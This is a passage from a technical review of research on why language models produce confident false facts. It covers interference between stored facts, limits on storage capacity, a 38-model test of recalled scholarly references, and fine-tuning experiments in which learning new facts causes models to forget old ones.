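Liang and colleagues also tested the original Qwen model on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly, and distance separated these perfectly from the 47 errors. But they had calculated the basin centres from those same 149 questions, so every correct answer had its own centre nearby and no wrong answer did. When they used only the centres for capitals, distance ranked the language questions worse than chance. They also didn't check whether the model had stored the correct answers to the 47 questions it got wrong, so it may have stored some of them but failed to recall them.

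Other researchers describe false answers as having their own basins. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports that pushing a model's states towards such a basin makes hallucination more likely. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a correct and a false basin that the model can reach from the same starting state, depending on which first token is randomly chosen. The model would then be committing to a decoding error, although it could have reached the correct answer from that state. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) shows how interference itself could create a false basin by combining two or more stored patterns into a new stable state that matches none of them. Finding a basin around a false answer therefore doesn't show what caused the error.

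Nichani and colleagues give a clearer example of false answers without interference. They proved that a simplified transformer goes through a training stage in which it has learned which answers suit each relation but not which subject each answer belongs to. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random country's capital. Each token in this model had its own dimension, so no directions overlapped. The researchers saw a similar stage in a network with overlapping random embeddings. Many confabulations are also the right kind of answer but wrong for the subject, including the invented dissertation titles in the first section.

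### Applying the result to pretrained models

The most common error in Ravfogel and colleagues' network was answering for the wrong relation. This would look odd in a chatbot, which might say "French" when asked for the capital of France. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their errors to a model confusing one capital with another, but that mistake is closer to their nearby-subject and nearby-answer families, which together made up only 5–6% of errors at 24 to 48 dimensions. The network's errors may differ from a chatbot's because all relations in its task share one pool of answers, so an answer to the wrong relation is never obviously the wrong type.

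Experimenters can produce the odd kind of error deliberately. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four pretrained models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. He took a model's internal state at the last token of a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it at the same position in a prompt about the capital of France. At the most effective middle layer, 79–86% of such swaps changed the relation but not the subject, producing the equivalent of "French". This fits the idea of a separate selection step.

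Agarwal also found that the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. If a model determines the type of answer that early, later interference might be more likely to produce a wrong answer of the right type. This is only a guess, because he did not study errors the models made on their own.

Pretrained models may also have enough room for the facts about any one subject. The toy network needed 64 to 128 dimensions for 16 answers. If the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, each answer would need about 7 to 13 dimensions when there are a million possible answers. A vector with 4,096 dimensions could then hold roughly 300 to 600 answers about one subject, if it held nothing else. Questions that chain several facts need much more room when the model answers them in a single pass, unless its MLP is very wide. Ravfogel and colleagues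 proved that writing out the intermediate answers avoids most of this increase.

But a pretrained model has no single embedding for most people's names, so its early layers have to combine several tokens and add what the model knows about the person. Ravfogel and colleagues could read answers from five pretrained models' internal states for the subject, usually best in the middle or later layers, though this does not show that the models use those answers. If earlier layers put the answers there, their weights must store the facts, and the limits in the older account apply again.

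Ravfogel and colleagues leave to future work whether errors in pretrained models fall into the same families. Unlike random facts, real facts vary widely in how often they appear in training data, and many can be partly guessed from related facts. The toy network also could not decline to answer. At 48 dimensions it divided its probability among several answers, and always choosing the highest-scoring one hid that uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows how interference can make an answer wrong, but not why a model would give it confidently.

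## Scholarly references recalled by 38 models

The networks in the last two sections were small enough for the experimenters to choose every feature or fact. Nobody can do that with a deployed model, so Smith and colleagues tested for interference indirectly. They worked out how recall should depend on a model's size and a topic's popularity if interference limits it, then checked whether real models match that prediction.

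### The test

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models, counting different settings of the same model separately, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics formed six groups, each running from broad to narrow. The health group, for example, went from health in general to infectious disease, malaria prevention and insecticide-treated bed nets. OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, listed between 32 and 8.6 million works per topic. The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they used these counts as a proxy for how often each topic appears in it.

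The prompt told the models to give only a list, with no commentary, so they had little room to say they didn't know. They produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested and refused only once. The test therefore measures what models write when they have to answer, and cannot show whether they would have answered if the prompt had let them decline. The models in the main analysis always chose the highest-scoring token, so their errors did not come from random sampling.

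An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found. Matching fields raised the authenticity score and contradicted fields lowered it. Another language model, Kimi K2, judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The final quality score, between 0 and 1, is authenticity multiplied by relevance.

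Smith and colleagues disclose that Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors therefore checked the service against human ratings, excluding his. It agreed with the raters on 94.4% of 288 references. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper, and it never accepted a fabricated one. These errors would make the models look slightly worse than they are.

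### From overlap to a recall curve

The derivation starts from the readout formula, in which a fact's own signal competes with interference from other facts. Each step adds an assumption:

1. A model with P parameters has N dimensions available for facts, where N grows as a power of P: N ∝ P^g.
2. The facts' directions are close to random, so two of them typically overlap by 1/√N. This is the noise level, and it falls as P^(−g/2).
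3. A fact that appears f times in training has a signal of strength f^b.
4. Within a topic that has S works, the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to S^d · k^(−c). This is Zipf's law, which describes how quickly word and concept frequencies fall with rank. The exponent d is below 1 because additional papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.
5. The model recalls a fact if its signal exceeds the noise.

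The last condition becomes (S^d · k^(−c))^b > P^(−g/2). Solving it for k gives the rank of the rarest fact the model can recall:

k* ∝ P^(g/2bc) · S^(d/c)

Dividing k* by the total number of facts, M, gives the share recalled. On a logarithmic scale, this share depends on a weighted sum of log P and log S. Smith and colleagues then pass the sum through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get a quality score between 0 and 1:

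quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

They chose the logistic function because it stays within those limits. The theory does not require it.

The researchers cannot test the assumptions separately with these data, because the fit determines only combinations of the exponents. The exception is c, which they estimated at 1.23 from the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex. The noise level in step 2 also leaves out the number of active competitors.

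Another difficulty is that the derivation holds M fixed. If the number of facts in a topic grew in proportion to its works, the share recalled would shrink as topics got larger, because d/c is less than 1. The experiment asked for only ten references, so it measured how well a model knows the ten it produces most easily, not the share it recalls. A broad topic has more famous papers, which could raise the score even if the signal for each paper stayed the same.

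### The fitted curve

The main fit used 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. With P in billions, it gave

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a topic with 1.2 million works, such as climate change, the sum is 1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19 = 1.47, and the logistic function turns this into 0.81. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

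| Parameters | Topic with 1.2 million works | Topic with 32 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Size matters much more than topic frequency in this formula. Making a model ten times larger offsets a more than thousandfold drop in the number of works on a topic.

The curve explains 59.9% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points. A straight line in the same two variables explains 56.6%, so the S-shape contributes little. The fit treats all 384 results as independent, although each model contributes 24 of them, so the published error margins are too narrow.

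Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Even within one family, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Differences in training, which the formula doesn't include, must account for some of these gaps.

Extending the formula beyond the sizes tested is also risky. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

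### Errors along the curve

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. On the floor, the smallest models produce references by filling in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only about a tenth of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

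On the ramp, reference quality rises with model size and topic frequency, and models often name a real paper but get some of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B model and 72% from the 405B base model. The share it could not verify at all was 42% for the 8B model, 18% for the 70B and 13% for the 405B. At the ceiling, further improvement becomes harder. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than the first three models' scores.

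The template errors are poor evidence for interference. A model would repeat "Smith" if it had learned the format of a reference and which surnames are common, but nothing about the topic's literature. Smith and colleagues accept that their derivation probably fails at this end of the curve, where the number of dimensions available for facts may be effectively zero.

Mixed-up details on the ramp are more promising. If interference caused them, the wrong authors and years should often belong to papers whose representations overlap with the correct paper's. Smith and colleagues scored whether each field was right, but did not trace where the wrong details came from. They also did not measure the models' activations, so they could not tell which papers' representations overlapped.

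The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations. For the 405B model, the median was 806 citations in the base version and 589 in a fine-tuned version. Across ten models, the median citation count roughly halved with each tenfold increase in model size. This is consistent with noise falling as models grow, which would let weaker signals through. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that larger models have learned more papers, including less famous ones.

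### The same curve from missing knowledge

The knowledge-gap account needs only two claims, both well supported: models are less likely to learn rare facts, and small models hold fewer facts.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. It reports correlational and causal evidence that accuracy rises with the number of these documents. *PhantomBench* (2026) states that fabrication is well established to be concentrated among rare concepts, and that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. A model cannot have stored facts about a nonexistent concept, so in those cases there is no correct answer for interference to obscure.

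The effect is also strong for scholarly papers. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% in all three models. For the most-cited papers, it was about 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude. The researchers also found that highly cited papers appear more often in two open training corpora, which supports using citations as a measure of frequency.

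In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models of different sizes can store. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies. Every attribute was generated at random, so they could calculate how many bits the models had learned. The models stored at most about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. A person's attributes came to 47.6 bits, so storing them took about 24 parameters at two bits per parameter.

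Other training text also takes up this space. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of the useful texts raised this to half. A model can therefore fail to learn a fact even if it has enough parameters to hold it.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, explain this competition as a packing problem. In their idealised model, each bit of capacity goes wherever it most reduces the test loss, the prediction error on new text. Spending a bit on a fact is worth more if the fact is frequent. Spending it on general web text is worth less as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. For a model with capacity C, the value of that last bit falls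 as 1/C^(1+a), where a is the exponent in the scaling law for web text. The model stores a fact of frequency f only if

log f + (1 + a) log C > constant

If capacity is proportional to parameter count, this is a threshold on a weighted sum of log frequency and log size, as in the interference account, but it involves no overlap. Facts within a topic vary in frequency, so the share of them above the threshold rises gradually from zero to one as the sum increases, giving an S-shaped curve in the same two variables.

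Gu and colleagues tested the threshold by training models on web text mixed with 10,000 invented biographies of varying frequency. The minimum frequency needed for learning was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.15, close to the 1.28 they had predicted. When biographies made up a fifth of its training text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the minimum popularity a real subject needed for facts about it to be learned also generally fell with model size.

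The fitted coefficients do not distinguish between the two accounts either. The coefficient for size is 3.2 times the coefficient for topic frequency. The packing account predicts this ratio if a fact's frequency grows roughly as S^0.4, and the interference account predicts it if g/(2bd) equals 3.2, but nobody has measured b or d. Smith and colleagues say only that the data are consistent with their curve but do not single it out.

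The results of a larger study are just as consistent with models lacking the knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions that Li wrote in seven tiers of obscurity. It explains the results with a simple cutoff, where a model has memorised only the facts above it. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve in log parameters, and size explains 91% of the variance in overall accuracy across 93 open models. Some of this regularity comes from the design, because Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed.

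Mixture-of-experts models may help distinguish the interference account from the storage capacity account. They contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variance in these models' accuracy, while the parameters active on each token explain 41%. Smith and colleagues also found that these models follow the general trend when plotted by total parameters, and suggest that total parameters set the noise level. Storage capacity is a more direct explanation, because extra experts add room for facts without widening the residual stream. Interference can explain the result only if the relevant overlap lies within the experts' weights, which neither study measured.

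### Facts stored imprecisely

When a memory is too small to store every fact perfectly, it can in principle make fewer errors by keeping an imprecise trace of them all than by storing some perfectly and omitting the rest. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) calculates the lowest possible error rate when a memory of B bits has to hold M random facts, each with K possible answers. Perfect storage takes log₂K bits per fact, or 3.32 bits when K is 10, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If 500 facts share the same 160 bits, at least 65% of the answers must be wrong. Storing 48 facts perfectly and guessing the other 452 would get about 81% wrong.

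There is some evidence that models do this. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that once a data set exceeds a model's capacity, the total amount memorised stays constant and the model divides it evenly among the items. Wang and colleagues trained adapters of different sizes on random facts. In Qwen3-8B, errors on facts the model had seen rose as the number of facts grew, and larger adapters delayed the rise. In a test of another model, errors on unseen entities stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

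These experiments deliberately varied the amount of room, which Smith and colleagues could not do. They show that a model can be trained on a fact and still lose it for lack of room, so errors don't come only from facts missing from the training data. But Wang and colleagues did not measure overlap, and their bound applies to every way of compressing facts. Interference is one way a memory holding too many facts could lose precision, as in the one-layer transformer in the previous section.

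Heavy overlap does not always cause errors, even near a model's storage limit. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. It needed only about 19 dimensions to learn 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Random directions in 19 dimensions typically overlap by 0.23, fifteen times as much as in 4,096 dimensions. The model still made no mistakes while storing roughly two bits per parameter, counting embeddings.

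That result depended on careful training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew much faster with the number of facts. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in how many facts they hold, which may partly explain the wide gaps between models of equal size in the reference test.

### Recognising authors the model cannot name

Zhong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could recognise authors it failed to name by giving it four possible author lists for each paper. For papers with at most two citations, the model could name almost none of the authors, but it picked the right list with 79% accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The researchers conclude that most of the errors are failures of retrieval, since a model that lacked the knowledge should also fail to recognise the authors.

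That conclusion may be too strong. Papers with so few citations hardly appear in the open corpora that Zhong and colleagues searched. The model could have chosen the right author list by knowing who works on the subject, without having stored who wrote the paper. When the researchers replaced a true author with a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts, but stayed well above chance. Some of the remaining success could still come from general knowledge about the authors, so the test does not show how many author lists the model had stored.

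A retrieval failure need not involve interference either. Zhong and colleagues could predict a paper's citation count from the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before the models began to answer. Suppressing the direction that carried this information caused more errors on papers whose authors the models had otherwise named correctly. Suppressing random directions of the same size had a smaller effect. The models therefore seem to use an internal signal of how well known a paper is. The experiment did not measure the overlap between papers, so it cannot show whether competing papers had obscured the right names.

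## Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. It lets researchers test directly whether learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. They can record which questions a model answers correctly, fine-tune it on new facts and then ask the same questions again.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers the model already knew. It learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its errors on facts it had known before rose linearly with the number of unknown facts it learned. When they trained it only on unknown facts, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions whose answers it had known well if they stopped early, but only 55.8% if they continued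 until it had learned the training set.

Errors also rose on types of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that training had taught the model a habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

### Three possible causes

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with two others. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model every question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts held out of training.

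In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% during the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The model had answered every held-out question correctly before training, so its errors could not come from facts it had never stored.

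The three explanations make different predictions:

- If the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown facts should do similar harm, whatever their subjects are called.
- If the model runs out of room, new facts should push out old ones of every kind, and the damage should grow with the number of new facts.
- If new facts interfere with old ones, the damage should fall mainly on facts whose subjects have similar representations to the new subjects.

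### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To separate these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model only one kind of fact, which country a place is in. They invented the places and assigned each a random real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers taught the model between a thousand and a million of these facts, and it learned all of them with either kind of name.

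After fine-tuning on a million facts with name-like subjects, accuracy on real places had dropped 39 percentage points from its peak. When the subjects were random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Changing the answers from real countries to invented names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell 38–41 points after a million facts with name-like subjects and about 4 points after a million with identifiers.

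Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like subject with tokens from random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between each kind of name and real cities in the model's last layer. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about subjects with each kind of name.

| Subjects of the new facts | Cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
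|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model forgot more when the new subjects more closely resembled real cities. Because the researchers measured the overlap before training, fine-tuning can't have created it. None of the experiments in the earlier sections deliberately varied overlap in a pretrained language model while keeping the number of facts the same.

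A shortage of storage capacity cannot explain the 39-point loss. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million of these facts need less than 8 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the estimate from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the model can hold about 3 billion bits. Even if it was already full, storing the facts would have displaced only about a quarter of one percent of its contents. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model is short of capacity.

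The results also count against a general habit of guessing, because the identifiers exposed the model to just as many unknown facts. But the model may have learned a narrower habit of guessing a country for anything that looks like a place name, which would affect Milan but not a random identifier. This is harder to rule out because replacing tokens makes a name look less like a place as well as lowering its cosine. A probe that Kaplan and colleagues trained to recognise cities ranked the four kinds of name in the same order.

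The wrong answers could help settle this. If interference caused them, the model should tend to give Milan the country it had learned for the most similar invented places. If the model was guessing, its answers should depend much less on those places. Kaplan and colleagues did not report which countries the model gave.

The invented names also reuse tokens from real ones. Tokens in place names are often associated with a particular country, and training on a million random pairings makes the model ignore those associations. That would still be interference, but between tokens rather than whole places. Repeating the experiment with invented names that share no tokens with the test places could show how much of the damage comes from this overlap.

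### How one update reaches another fact

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with the associative memory that Nichani and colleagues used. If kₓ is the vector of subject x, called its key, and u_y is the vector of answer y, the score of that answer is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it already knows that Milan is in Italy, and one training step now teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Its gradient with respect to each answer's score is that answer's probability, minus 1 if the answer is correct. With a learning rate of η, the step therefore changes the matrix by

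ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The change in the score of answer y for Milan follows by multiplying ΔW by Milan's key:

u_yᵀ ΔW k_Milan = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Milan appears only in the last factor, the overlap between the two keys. If the keys have length one, the change in each score for Milan equals the change in the matching score for Bergadena multiplied by the cosine between the keys.

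For example, suppose the model scores Italy 3 points above Greece as Milan's country, and training raises Greece by 5 points relative to Italy for Bergadena. If the cosine between the two cities' vectors is 0.71, Greece also gains 3.55 points on Italy for Milan, so the model places Milan in Greece. If the cosine is 0.45, Greece gains only 2.25 points, and the model still answers Italy.

With many new facts, the random countries push Milan's scores in different directions and partly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new keys. A fact is lost if this disturbance exceeds its margin m, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. In a space of d dimensions, Kaplan and colleagues estimate

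P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function. The formula implies that the model should forget insecure facts more easily, and it did. Accuracy on facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with only some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%, a loss of 21 points, while well-known facts lost about 13 points from where they started.

The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, that every new fact has a different answer, and that none of these answers is correct for the old fact. The experiment violated the assumptions about answers, since each country was the answer for thousands of invented places. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

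Even some of those predictions fail when S is calculated from the published cosines. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like subjects, it cannot exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. One possible reason is that a language model's internal vectors often share a large common component, which raises all their cosines without making two subjects any easier to confuse. The experiment is good evidence that similar subjects cause more forgetting, but the formula is at best a rough guide to how this happens.

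### Movement inside the model

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the representations of held-out places moved during training on 10,000 new facts. They recorded the vector at the last token of each place's name in a middle layer, and defined drift as one minus its cosine similarity with the original vector. Drift reached about 5% during the first pass, as the model learned the format, whether the new facts had random identifiers or name-like subjects. It then stayed at about that level with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like subjects.

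With name-like subjects, the held-out places also moved relative to one another, and the cosine between a pair of them changed by about 0.07 on average. They moved away from the new places as well, and the average cosine between the groups fell by about 0.09. A plausible reason is that the model has to separate Bergadena from real cities to give it an arbitrary country, and this displaces the cities.

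This damage differs from the damage in the derivation, where the keys stay fixed and the scores change. Either kind could make the model place Milan in Greece. The experiment shows that forgetting and drift increase together, but not how much of the forgetting is due to drift.

### Self-distillation

If a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, freezing some of its weights avoids most of the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts but learned only 1% of the new ones. Self-distillation protects old facts while letting the model learn new ones.

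In self-distillation, the model first trains for one pass on known facts, and the researchers save a copy. Training then continues on known and unknown facts with an extra penalty whenever the model's probabilities for the next token move away from the copy's:

loss = prediction error + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues compared this penalty with four methods that restrict the weights instead: weight decay; a penalty that keeps the weights close to a saved copy; elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which applies a stronger penalty to weights that seem important for known facts; and LoRA, which trains a small adapter. They compared the methods using the best setting they tried for each.

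| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from saved weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

With self-distillation, accuracy fell 2 points from its 93% peak, instead of about 15. A much stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

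The associative memory can explain the difference. A weight penalty limits the size of an update, which depends on the key for Bergadena and the answer vectors but not on the key for Milan. The penalty is therefore the same for an update that disturbs Milan as for any other update of the same size. Self-distillation penalises changes in the scores for the places in its training data. Milan is not one of those places, but its key overlaps with theirs, so keeping their scores steady also helps keep Milan's steady.

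Most of the benefit of self-distillation came from a small part of the output. When Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens the saved copy considered most likely at each position, the model lost about 3 points after learning 10,000 name-like facts. With 76 random tokens it lost about 10 points, as it did without self-distillation. The penalty seems to help mainly by protecting the ranking of plausible answers.

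The success of self-distillation is weaker evidence for interference than the experiment with names. The saved copy had not yet trained on unknown facts, so imitating it could also stop the model from learning to guess confidently. *MixSD* (2026) proposes that forgetting depends on how far the training answers are from the model's own predictions. This would explain why staying close to those predictions helps, without involving overlap between subjects. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier studies in which forgetting often reflected a change in how a model responds, not a loss of ability.

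### Less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe another mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. When they replaced the training questions for one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that attribute for the test group fell by more than half.

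The model also attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. The more unknown facts the training data contained, the further this attention fell and the more errors the model made. Dang and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. The penalty substantially reduced errors on the affected attribute and on a separate set of real-world questions, which suggests that the changes in attention partly caused the errors.

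If the name in a question has less influence on the model's answer, the rest of the question has more. Dang and colleagues varied wording and meaning separately in a set of reasoning tasks. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7% on tasks with different wording but the same meaning. Short factual questions share much of their wording, which may explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw errors spread to new types of question.

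Shared wording can't explain the difference between Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for both. Forgetting also doesn't require changes to the attention layers' weights. When they froze those weights and trained only the MLPs, the model forgot as much as in standard fine-tuning. Attention could still have shifted, because the frozen layers received different inputs. Weaker attention to the name and interference between similar names may also work together, since a model that picks up less of the name has less information to distinguish Milan from similar names.

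### Damaged access to stored facts

A model that forgets a fact in these experiments may still have it stored. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a smaller set of known ones. When the known facts made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy on the test questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in throughout training worked less well. Accuracy recovered even for attributes missing from the final set, so the model can't simply have relearned those answers.

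*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a transformer whose recall of old facts collapsed and then returned while it was still training only on new ones. Early in this training, the representations of the old facts all shifted together, which blocked recall without erasing the facts. Once the model had learned the new facts, its normalisation step, which rescales the activations, undid the shift. In a pretrained language model, recall of the old facts returned only if the answers to the new facts could not be guessed from their subjects. Removing one direction from each weight update also restored recall, without reducing accuracy on the new facts.

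*MoRFI* uses sparse autoencoders to look for the damage. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven data sets of equal size, whose share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. They then searched the middle layer for features that became steadily stronger or weaker as that share rose. To check whether these features mattered, they steered the models trained only on unknown facts, one feature at a time.

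| Model | Accuracy after training on known facts | After training on unknown facts | With the best single feature steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

Steering one feature recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the lost accuracy. Steering features that had not changed with the training data mostly made the models worse. The researchers had picked the best features from hundreds of candidates, which could have exaggerated the gains, but those features gave nearly the same average improvement on a separate test set.

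For the top features, the model trained on known facts also correctly answered between 72% and 87% of the questions that steering corrected. If steering had corrected wrong answers at random, that share would have been at most 44%, judging by the models' overall accuracy. So the gains were mostly on facts that the original model could probably recall. But many of the gains were on questions about a work's country of origin, where a steered model could improve just by naming common countries more often.

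Two of the best features in Llama respond to places such as cities, countries and regions, and answers improved most often on questions about countries and capitals. This fits the idea that training on new facts disturbs a representation that many related facts share. But *MoRFI* did not measure how much the new subjects overlapped with the old ones. The best settings also pushed features well beyond their levels in the model trained on known facts, so steering did not simply undo the damage. The researchers say their results don't establish that the models forget through these features.

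### From invented places to ordinary confabulation

Kaplan and colleagues' result concerns structural overlap. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly because both look like cities, and a model with more dimensions would probably do the same. The forgetting therefore doesn't show that the model was short of dimensions or that superposition caused the errors. In their formula, accidental overlap enters through the answers, because random answer vectors typically overlap by 1/√d. To test that part of the formula, they would have to change the model's width while keeping the overlap between subjects the same.

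The experiment with names used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also forgot known facts during standard fine-tuning, finishing 11–12 points below versions trained only on known facts, compared with 18 points for the smaller model. Self-distillation reduced that gap to 2–3 points. The forgetting and the remedy therefore carry over to the larger models, but these results don't show that interference between similar names causes the forgetting there. All of these models are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

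Fine-tuning on a million invented places with random countries is also an extreme test. Kaplan and colleagues tried a more ordinary one with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. With standard fine-tuning, the small model's accuracy on well-known facts rose at first, then fell to 7.4 points below the highest level in any run. It finished only 2.6 points below its starting level, a loss of about six of the 229 test questions. With self-distillation, it finished 3.1 points above its starting level.

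Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. Many confabulations are about facts a model may never have learned, such as the title of an obscure dissertation, and forgetting during fine-tuning can't explain those. Similar damage could occur during pretraining, when a model learns about millions of people and places with similar names. But pretraining mixes old and new facts and repeats many of them, which gives the model chances to relearn what it has lost. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether interference between similar subjects survives that repetition.

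## Predicting errors from the angles between representations

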